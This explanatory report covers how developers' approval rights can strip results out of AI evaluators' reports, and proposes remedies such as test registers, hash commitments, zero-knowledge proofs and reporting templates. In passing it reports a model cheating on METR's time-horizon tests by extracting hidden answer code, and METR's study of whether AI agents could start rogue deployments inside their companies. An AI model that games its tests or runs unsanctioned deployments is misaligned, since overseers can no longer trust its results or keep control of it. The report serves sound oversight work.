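# Making omissions from AI evaluators' reports verifiable

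## How evaluators' reports are made and what can go missing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies build them. The company that builds a model (the developer) tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Many developers also let an outside organisation (an evaluator) run its own tests or check the developer's argument that the model is safe. The evaluator often publishes a report, which the public and governments may take as an independent opinion. But the evaluator is not fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model and confidential information about it. In return, the developer often gets an approval right, a contract term that lets it review, redact or veto what the evaluator publishes. Readers of the published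 report then have little way to tell what it would have contained without the developer's review.

The field of AI evaluation is small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive the people supervising them. SecureBio works on biological risks. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, and the US government runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently give it copies with safeguards weakened or removed. CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and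 OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money more easily than it can do without the developer's models. METR relies on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of these in partnership with a developer. The other three, which it produced with no company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. A developer decides who gets access to a model that exists only on its own servers, especially one that is not yet on sale.

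### One assessment from start to finish

METR has written more openly than most evaluators about its own terms, so one of its projects can illustrate the general process. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' defences.

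Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the working text that a model writes before it answers), and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally. Content can go missing at this stage, because access limits which tests an evaluator can run. Some reviews involve no testing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that document, and told readers so. If an evaluator wants to run a test but cannot get the necessary access and does not disclose this, the public report will contain nothing on the subject.

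Once the tests are run, evaluators can leave out a result, and another METR project shows how much this can matter. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. If it had published only the first, every sentence in the report could still have been true, and no outsider could have known that the other two existed.

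In the four-company pilot, METR wrote a private report for each participant after testing. The participants then decided which non-public information about themselves METR could disclose, and could remove or anonymise any of it. METR told readers about a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it described as "a subjective judgment call". It also acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its key claims had been removed without any note in the text.

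The last stage is the public report, where the wording of conclusions can change. The pilot gave companies no right to approve this text, but they received a courtesy draft one week before publication. After hearing from them, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. METR also depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it wrote that in some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also took care not to invite comparisons between companies. Holding back those claims may have been ordinary good editing, but readers have only METR's word for how weak and marginal they were. A ban on developer vetoes would not have changed this, because METR made the cuts itself.

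OpenAI had more control over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, where its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and it reported that their review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

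An entire engagement can also go unreported. Until a company in the pilot approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public learning that it had taken part. METR's usual confidentiality policy makes such a departure even harder to notice. Under the policy, which METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and they use codenames to discuss it. Four companies appear in the pilot report, but outsiders can't tell from it whether any others started and left.

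These terms vary between engagements, even with the same developer. When Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on October 20, 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part. They reported no redactions and only minor changes, mostly to wording, after Anthropic's feedback. Five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had announced a different arrangement for later work, which gives METR staff roughly the same access as employees. Under this arrangement, Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, communications with lawyers and model architecture. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified,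 as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

### Omission and softening

Content can go missing in two ways, which call for different remedies. An omission is a result, test or piece of evidence that exists but is left out of the published report. Softening removes no results but describes or interprets them more mildly than the evidence supports.

In an invented example, an evaluator runs 12 tests of whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and the results are mixed. It would be omission if the published report left out the two tests on which the model did best. The conclusion may follow fairly from the other ten, so even the most careful reader will find nothing wrong with it. It would be softening if the report included all 12 tests with their correct scores but changed the draft's "we cannot rule out that the model provides meaningful help" to "we found no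 significant evidence that the model provides meaningful help".

Both of those sentences can be true, because a short test with few attempts may neither find a danger nor rule it out. But readers of the published wording may think the question has been answered, when the draft made clear that it was still open.

Anyone with a trustworthy list of the tests can catch the omission by counting, without knowing anything about viruses or seeing any dangerous details. Counting won't reveal softening; for that, a reader needs an earlier draft to compare or an expert to judge the 12 scores afresh. But softening leaves the evidence in the report, so an expert reader can still dispute the interpretation.

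Some real cases are hard to classify. When a company removes a detail that supports a claim, it omits the detail but also makes the claim look weaker, much as if it had softened the claim. A test that nobody ran is not strictly an omission, because there is no result to leave out. Readers can tell that it is missing only if somebody recorded beforehand that the test was due.

### Danger, commerce and embarrassment

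Evaluators are right to withhold some information. If an evaluator publishes the exact prompts that got a model to explain a step in making a nerve agent, it has published part of a recipe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the risk of harm from spreading true information an "information hazard", and classified the types at length in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. His category is very wide, and includes the loss of intellectual property and plain embarrassment as well as weapons designs. Whether an evaluator should cut a passage therefore depends on who would suffer the harm, not only on whether the passage is an information hazard.

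Where the danger is to the public, the harm falls on strangers who had no part in the decision. This is a strong reason to keep a passage off the internet, and a weak reason to keep it from a government laboratory or an expert with a security clearance. Commercial secrecy protects the developer: its training methods, its model architecture, how much computing power it has. The interest is legitimate, but it fades as the technology ages, and a regulator bound to confidentiality can read such material at little cost to the company. Embarrassment also protects the developer, and it is no good reason for withholding anything, because a report that can contain only welcome findings is not much of an evaluation. (Customer data and legal advice are narrower grounds, and few people would dispute them.)

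Developers tend not to separate these reasons when they explain omissions. Anthropic wrote that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Both reasons are fair. But a reader who finds a gap in a report usually cannot tell which one applied, and so cannot tell whether the passage could safely go to a regulator, or to everyone in two years' time. Developers are unlikely to give embarrassment as a reason, so a company that wants an embarrassing passage removed will cite misuse or commercial sensitivity instead.

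Facts that would help rival developers move faster can be withheld on grounds of both danger and commerce. Suppose an evaluator learns that a company has found a way to hand a large part of its research to AI agents, and sees measurements of how much time this saves. Publishing the method would harm the company commercially by ending its lead. It could also speed up every competitor, including those with weaker safeguards, and leave everyone less time to make the systems safe, which would harm the public if fast progress is itself dangerous. The developer can sincerely give the public-spirited reason and still profit from withholding the method, and an outsider cannot separate the two motives. Yet there is also a strong case for publishing this information. METR lists the speed-up of AI research by AI as one of three subjects on which the public needs more evidence from inside the companies,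 along with whether AI agents have harmful tendencies and whether they could get away with acting on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about this speed-up, as is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published alongside it in November.

### The rules so far

Public rules have little direct effect on evaluators' reports. The four instruments described here are addressed to developers, so what an evaluator may publish still depends mostly on its contract. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, and must publish a safety framework and account for catastrophic risks when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act,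 signed in December 2025, covers much the same companies and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to fine such developers under that Act since August 2026. The newest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether these work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally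 binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

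### What "verifiable" means

Whether an omission can be verified depends on who is checking, which record they have, and when they have it. A proposal that doesn't specify all three doesn't yet promise much. For example, METR stated that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone at METR or OpenAI who holds the drafts could check this, but an outside reader can't. By contrast, in May 2026 METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of its review of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, with an appendix on the differences, so anyone can compare the two. Timing matters as much as access. A record that opens in five years can't help a government decide about a model this month, although the people writing a report may behave better if they know the record will open.

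Any proposed remedy therefore raises four questions: what record it creates, who can check that record, whether it catches a missing result or only a missing sentence, and what dangerous information it might release. METR's two published versions form a record that any reader can check, and they release nothing that METR had not already decided to publish. Comparing them reveals changes in wording or content between one version and the next, but not a test that both versions leave out or anything that went missing before the original.

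Fuller records make the question about leaks harder. Exposing a missing test result requires someone to have kept a trace of it, and that trace can be worth stealing. Even from a bare entry that a certain attack on a model succeeded, an attacker learns that the attack is worth trying. Attackers already target evaluators. In 2026 they stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later systematically probed its public-facing systems, according to an August entry in METR's *Updates*, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

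## Registering tests and committing to results before publication

Readers need a list of tests to catch an omission, and that list is most trustworthy if the evaluator published it before anyone knew the results. Researchers call this preregistration. A preregistration for an AI evaluation would include the date, the model version, the planned tests, the number of attempts at each, the scoring rules, the score that would count as worrying, and the results the evaluator promises to publish.

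The scoring rules matter as much as the list. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended heavily on how it counted cheating. If an evaluator in that position published only one figure, a registered rule on cheating would tell readers whether it had chosen its method before or after seeing the results. (An evaluator can also register what it would conclude from each possible result, which helps more against softening than against omission.)

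A detailed public plan also creates risks. A developer could train its model on the announced tasks, and a list of the hardest steps in growing a virus is itself dangerous to publish. An evaluator can avoid most of this risk by publishing an outline, such as "12 tests of help with growing a virus", and sealing the details with a commitment, a short published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it.

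### Registers of medical trials

Medicine has tried preregistration on a large scale. Researchers running a clinical trial enter its planned outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge the treatment, in a public register that dates the entry. The law requires this in the United States and several other places. Primary outcomes answer the trial's main question, and secondary outcomes answer its other questions.

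Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether published trials kept to their plans, using all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, a register entry. One researcher compared the plan with the published report outcome by outcome, another checked the comparison, and a senior colleague repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's researchers had declared the change.

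The plans specified 97 primary outcomes and 818 secondary outcomes. The published reports omitted 19 of the primary outcomes and 367 of the secondary ones. They also included 365 unplanned outcomes without noting that they were new. The team didn't judge motives, and a missing outcome wasn't necessarily an unwelcome one. But they cite an earlier review which found that switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half the trials where this was checked.

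The COMPare team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. *JAMA* replied that it would not ordinarily consider letters that "simply note discrepancies with the trial registration". The *New England Journal* answered that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals cited lack of space, although the average report included more than five unplanned outcomes.

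Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected more persuasively that planned outcomes can turn out to be badly chosen, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that the reporting standard they had applied allows any change, as long as the authors declare it. AI evaluators will need that freedom more than medical researchers do, because a model can behave in ways that nobody planned for, and a test added halfway through may be the most informative one. A register for evaluations should therefore let evaluators add and drop tests freely, as long as they record the date and reason for each change.

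Experience with medical trials suggests that a register lets people count omissions but doesn't ensure that anyone will count them or correct the report afterwards. The missing outcomes got past the editors of some of the most closely read journals in medicine. An evaluation register would probably work better if it numbered every promised result and the report had to account for each number, so that a reader could compare the two in minutes. It would also need one authoritative entry per evaluation. For one medical trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol.

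### Sealing a result

A register entry records what an evaluator planned to do. The evaluator can also commit to what it found before the developer has a chance to comment. The usual tool for this commitment is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash or find two files with the same hash.

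Committing to a finding takes four steps:

1. The evaluator writes down the finding, m, for example "Test 7: fail".
2. It generates a long random number, r, known as a salt.
3. It computes c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function, and publishes c somewhere that an outsider dates.
4. Later it publishes r and m. Anyone can compute H(r, m) and check that the answer is c.

The evaluator can't swap "fail" for "pass" in the meantime, because it would need a different message that produces the same c.

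The salt prevents readers from working out the result by guessing. If the evaluator published only H("fail"), a reader could compute H("pass") and H("fail") and see which one matched, even if the hash function was secure. A score out of 50 has only 51 candidates, which a laptop can try in well under a second, and a standard sentence with one number in it is no safer. If the salt is 256 random bits, the reader also has to guess which of 2^256 possible salts the evaluator used.

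Small mistakes can undo this protection. If the evaluator uses the same salt for all its findings, opening one reveals the salt and lets readers test guesses about the others. The salt also needs a fixed length, so that it's clear where the salt ends and the finding begins. Otherwise, an evaluator that committed to a salt followed by "11 failures" could later count the first "1" as part of the salt and claim that the finding was "1 failures".

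An evaluator worried about a developer's right to approve its report would do best to commit to its draft by publishing a hash of it just before sending it for review. The public cannot learn the draft's content from the hash, so the developer has little reason to object. When the evaluator later releases the draft, readers can compare it with the published report and find any softened wording or missing results. The evaluator could also show the draft privately to a regulator, for instance, who could check it against the hash to confirm that it is the version from before the review.

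### Eight findings under one hash

A report usually has many findings, and an evaluator may be able to publish some of them years before others. It can commit to all of them at once with a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. With eight numbered findings, the evaluator first hashes each one with its own salt, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, and then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left:

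| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Findings | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | H(h1234, h5678) |

The evaluator publishes only the root. To open finding 3, it releases the finding, its salt and the sibling hashes h4, h12 and h5678. A reader computes h3 from the finding and the salt, then combines h3 with h4 to get h34, h34 with h12 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get the final hash. If the final hash matches the published root, finding 3 was in the tree when the root was published. The reader learns nothing about the content of the other seven findings. Three sibling hashes are enough because halving eight three times leaves one, and a tree of a thousand findings would need only ten.

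The reader also learns that seven other findings exist, provided the evaluator fixed the size of the tree in advance, ideally by writing "finding 3 of 8" in the finding itself. The reader can't learn this from the hashes alone, because h5678 could cover four findings, one finding or four blank pages. The tree is therefore good evidence of how many findings the evaluator declared, but weaker evidence of how many it had.

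For eight findings, a list of eight salted hashes would work as well and be simpler. Trees become useful when software records thousands of test runs and publishing a hash for each would be unwieldy.

### Gaps in the method, and repairs

A commitment proves that somebody had a particular file by a particular date, and an evaluator under pressure has several ways round it.

An evaluator can leave a result out before committing. If a project produced 12 findings, a hash tree containing only ten of them will still pass every mathematical check. The best fix is to have the testing software write a hash to a log at the end of every run, so that people don't choose what gets recorded. If each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can delete one from the middle without changing all the later ones. Someone could still switch the logging off for an awkward test. But when the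 model runs on the developer's servers, the developer has its own record of the queries, so hiding a run would require both sides to cooperate. This gives some protection against a careless or dishonest evaluator, but very little if the evaluator and developer both want to hide the result.

An evaluator can also publish hashes of two drafts, one with a worrying conclusion and one with a reassuring conclusion, then later reveal whichever suits it and never mention the other. To prevent this, each engagement needs a single public identifier, with every commitment filed under it in a numbered series. An evaluator may have honest reasons for committing to several drafts, but readers would be able to see that it had committed to two and revealed only one, and could ask for the other.

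An evaluator can publish a hash of a finding and never reveal the finding itself. Outsiders can then see that something is sealed, but can't tell whether it is trivial or alarming. Promising an opening date helps, because outsiders can see if the evaluator breaks that promise. How long the opening can reasonably be delayed depends on the danger. The evaluator also needs a contractual right to reveal the finding, agreed before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer with an approval right can let the evaluator publish hashes and then refuse permission to reveal what they stand for.

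None of this helps if a developer can withdraw without the public learning that the engagement took place, as METR's pilot allowed. A public register would fix this if evaluators entered each engagement when they started work. Readers could then ask about any entry that still had no report after a year or so. Developers may resist, because an entry can reveal that they have an unreleased model ready for testing, which METR's codenames are meant to hide. As a compromise, the register could show the evaluator's name, the date and the identifier, but only a commitment to the developer's name, to be opened when the model goes on sale or after a fixed period. Readers could count the unreported engagements straight away and learn later whose they were. The salt would be essential here, because so few companies build frontier models that anyone could otherwise find the name by trying them all.

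### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale for a different kind of secret, the details of unpatched software flaws. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recognised that withholding these details made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of the documents they were withholding, and promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

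Anthropic's appendix lists 15 hashes. They cover, among other things, attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. According to a footnote, the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". In April, a sceptic could be sure only that Anthropic would be caught if it later produced documents that did not match the hashes.

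In May, Anthropic added a public ledger of hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the ledger's design, which includes several of the repairs above. Each hash covers a file in a fixed format, with the name of the software, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and ratings of its severity. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings to the entry once it has sent the report, and the name of the software when the disclosure period ends. The fields include no random salt, but a long technical description is hard to guess word for word, so it protects the hidden contents much as a salt would. A one-word test result would need a salt because it is easy to guess.

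Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. If someone edits a finding, the new version gets its own hash and entry, and the old entry stays, marked "withdrawn". Keeping both entries visible deals with the problem of two versions. But someone can still hide a finding by withdrawing its entry before it is opened, because the entry then shows only its hash and commitment date. Outsiders can count these withdrawals but can't check the reasons for them.

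The ledger is meant to include only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On November 2, 2026, it listed 7,349 hashes, while Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the other candidates may be false alarms or still awaiting human review, so the gap isn't evidence of concealment. But the ledger would look the same if Anthropic had left out a real and embarrassing flaw. This weakness would be worse for an evaluator that committed only to the findings it planned to publish, because the findings it was most likely to omit would never get a hash.

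The dates are also less reliable than they look, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Proving that a hash existed on a given day requires a copy kept by someone outside the company. People sometimes keep such records without being asked. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the headline figure of 1,596 disclosed flaws the day after the ledger appeared, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public mailing list for open-source security. A message like this could include an evaluator's root hash just as easily.

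About three weeks after the launch, Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compared the ledger with Anthropic's promises. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he counted 27 opened findings and ten that were still closed past the 90-day limit. Another 168 were due to reach it within a month. He couldn't simply call the ten late, because the disclosure policy also allows a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and wider exceptions. So many conditions make a promised date much less useful to an outside checker.

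Garrity also noticed that the ledger left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only flaw in Anthropic's April announcement that had a public catalogue number. (The ledger's November version includes it.) He could spot the omission because Anthropic had already described the flaw elsewhere. An outsider checking a sealed list of evaluation results would need a similar second source, such as a preregistered plan or the developer's own count of test runs.

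### Proving a claim about a secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets people check a claim about a secret while it stays hidden, whereas a hash lets them check the secret only once it is revealed. Suppose an evaluator holds 50 test scores and wants to show that their average is above 60% without revealing any of them. It writes a public program that checks whether the average is above 60%, runs the program on the secret scores, and produces a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly and output "yes". Anyone can verify the proof without learning anything about the individual scores beyond that answer. If the program also outputs a hash of the scores, the proof is tied to one particular file, which the evaluator can reveal later.

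Google's quantum computing team used this method in March 2026. It had designed a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things, with fewer resources. Babbush and Neven (2026) explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* why the team neither published the design nor simply announced the result. Publishing the design would have helped attackers, and announcing a frightening estimate that nobody could check might have damaged confidence in cryptocurrencies even without an attack.

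The proof concerns one step of the attack, an arithmetic operation called point addition. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) claim that they have a quantum circuit (a sequence of operations for a quantum computer) with a given hash, that it uses at most 1,175 error-corrected units of quantum memory and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations, and that it gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. A second proof covers a version that uses more memory and fewer operations.

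The program behind the proof hashes the secret circuit, generates the test inputs, simulates the circuit on each one, and checks the results and the resources the circuit uses. It derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so the team couldn't pick easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of all possible inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. An error rate below 1% is tolerable because the attack still works nearly every time.

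The proof doesn't cover the total number of operations in the attack, but readers can calculate it from formulas in the paper. The attack performs 28 point additions, each taking 2.7 million operations plus about 197,000 more to look up values in a table. The total is roughly 81 million, below the 90 million in Google's announcement. It makes sense to use the proof only for the part that readers can't see, since published reasoning is enough for the rest.

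A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the program that checks it. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), outsiders forged one by exploiting flaws in Google's program. Google has fixed the flaws and its scientific claims are unaffected, but anyone relying on such a proof is trusting software instead of experts.

By early June, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), other people had reproduced Google's hidden circuits and improved on them. The announcement may have helped them by showing specialists that a circuit of that size was possible. An evaluator that proves a dangerous result while hiding the method takes the same risk.

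Zero-knowledge proofs work well for evaluation results that a program can compute, such as "The model solved 37 of these 50 tasks, according to this scoring program." But the most important lines of a safety report tend to be judgments, such as "The model's advice would meaningfully help an amateur." An evaluator could prove that an expert signed a form containing that sentence, but no program can check whether the expert was right.

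The method also works better for showing that something exists than for showing that nothing else does. Google proved that it had a circuit that needed no more resources than it claimed, but it might also have one that needed fewer. Similarly, a developer could prove that its model failed 50 dangerous tasks and not mention a 51st on which it succeeded. Readers would still need the register of planned tests to catch the omission.

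### Running the test in sealed hardware

Proving a large model's answers in zero knowledge is slow, so some researchers use special hardware instead. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype around a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into or tamper with. They report that an earlier design that verified a model's runs with zero-knowledge proofs is orders of magnitude slower.

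In this procedure, an evaluator and a regulator first agree on the test questions and the scoring code. The evaluator loads these into the protected area in encrypted form, and the developer loads the encrypted model. Neither side sees the other's material, so the developer can't prepare for the test and the evaluator can't steal the model. The hardware runs the test, produces a single overall score, and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. It then publishes the statement in a public log. Later, a user of the model can check that the version they are using is the one that was tested.

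With ordinary commitments, someone still has to decide whether to enter each result, and running a test this way removes that decision. It does not stop a developer from refusing a test, and it does not cover tests run elsewhere. A preregistered list of the tests that must run inside the hardware would partly address these limits.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using three standard sets of questions. Their protected hardware had no graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The model produced about two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expected graphics processors with built-in protection to bring the extra cost down to about five times the normal price. Users also have to trust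 the hardware's maker, here Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware.

The prototype's most important limit for frontier evaluations is that it handles only fixed questions that software can score, and cheaper hardware wouldn't change that. METR's tests give a model long tasks on a computer, and someone has to look at how it reached its answers. If a sealed machine had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and released one signed score, the score would have been authentic and tied to the right model, but readers would not have known how much of it came from cheating.

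## Templates that require a statement on every risk domain

A register of tests helps only readers who look it up and compare it with the report. A reporting template can put part of that comparison into the report itself. Suppose a template has a row for each risk domain (a category of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattack), and the evaluator must choose one of five entries for every row:

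- "Tested and reported": the report gives the result of every test that the evaluator ran in this domain.
- "Tested and withheld": the evaluator has results but is leaving some or all of them out.
- "Tested in part": the evaluator ran only some of the tests it considered necessary, and reports those.
- "Not tested": the evaluator ran no tests and didn't ask for the access they would need.
- "Access refused": the evaluator asked in writing for the access it needed, and the developer declined or didn't answer.

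The evaluator adds a line of explanation to each entry and can't leave a row blank. An invented example for five domains might look like this:

| Risk domain | Entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tested and withheld | Ran 12 tests. Gave all results to a government laboratory, because the details could help an attacker. |
| Cyberattack | Tested and reported | Ran 20 tests. All 20 results are in chapter 3. |
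| Loss of control | Tested in part | Ran 8 of 14 planned tests before access to the model ended. |
| Manipulation of the public | Not tested | Has no specialist staff in this area. |
| Speeding up AI research | Access refused | Asked for internal usage data on March 3. The developer declined on March 10. |

Without the template, the same evaluator could publish only the chapter on cyberattack and a few pages on loss of control, and nobody outside would know about the 12 biological tests or the refused request. To hide the biological tests when using the template, it would have to write "not tested", a false statement that anyone with the testing records could disprove.

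The table discloses little, since it contains no methods or scores. But it is so coarse that an evaluator that left out the two worst of 12 results could still write "tested and reported", and readers could catch the omission only by checking the number of tests against a register. The table also doesn't prevent the softening of findings that are reported.

If the developer chose the template's rows, it could leave out an awkward domain. The EU's Code of Practice could supply a minimum set, because it names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims and report publicly on them. A template based on that proposal would have a row for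 each claim, so a developer could not easily make a claim that nobody checked. But it would have no row for a danger about which the developer had claimed nothing. With either template, the contract would have to exclude the entries from the developer's right of approval, or the developer could have "access refused" changed to "not tested" during review.

### What readers can infer from silence

A blank in an ordinary report could mean that nobody ran a test, that a test found nothing, that it found something alarming, or that the developer refused access. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel et al., 2026), which presents a system for putting published results in a common format, treats a missing field as a claim that nobody has made and leaves the cell empty. This is the honest choice for people compiling other people's reports, but readers still don't know why the cell is empty.

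Economists have an argument that blanks should not matter much. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. In AI evaluation, the seller corresponds to a developer that has a test result and can decide whether to publish it. Suppose the result is a number between 0 (worst for the developer) and 1 (best), with every value equally likely.

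If readers assume that a developer who publishes nothing has an average result of 0.5, every developer with a result above 0.5 does better by publishing. Once those developers publish, silence can only mean a result below 0.5, so readers lower their guess to 0.25. Developers with results between 0.25 and 0.5 then do better by publishing too, so the guess falls to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, nobody would need a template, because readers would assume the worst possible result whenever a developer was silent.

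The argument requires readers to be sure that a result exists. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed the case where they are unsure. Suppose readers think the developer has a result with probability p. A developer with a poor result can then stay silent and pass for one that has no result, and it will do so whenever its result is below some cut-off, t.

To find t, consider what readers should guess when they see silence. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and their best guess about the model is the overall average, 0.5. With probability p × t there is a result but the developer is hiding it, and such results average t/2. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

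guess = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t gains nothing either way, so the guess must equal t. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

Because results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, t is also the share of existing results that stay hidden:

| Readers' probability that a result exists | Share of results hidden, from the worst up |
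|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

In the first row, a developer with a disastrous result of 0 can say nothing, and readers will treat its model as a 0.41, not far below average. Requiring a statement on whether the evaluator tested the domain prevents this. If the entry is "tested and withheld", readers know that a result exists, so p becomes 1 and they can no longer mistake the developer for one that has no result to withhold. If the entry is "not tested", they know that there is no result to draw inferences about.

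The third row shows how firm the statement has to be. Even if readers are 99% sure that a result exists, the worst 9% of results stay hidden. A template with vague entries, or one that evaluators often fill in carelessly, would therefore lose much of its value.

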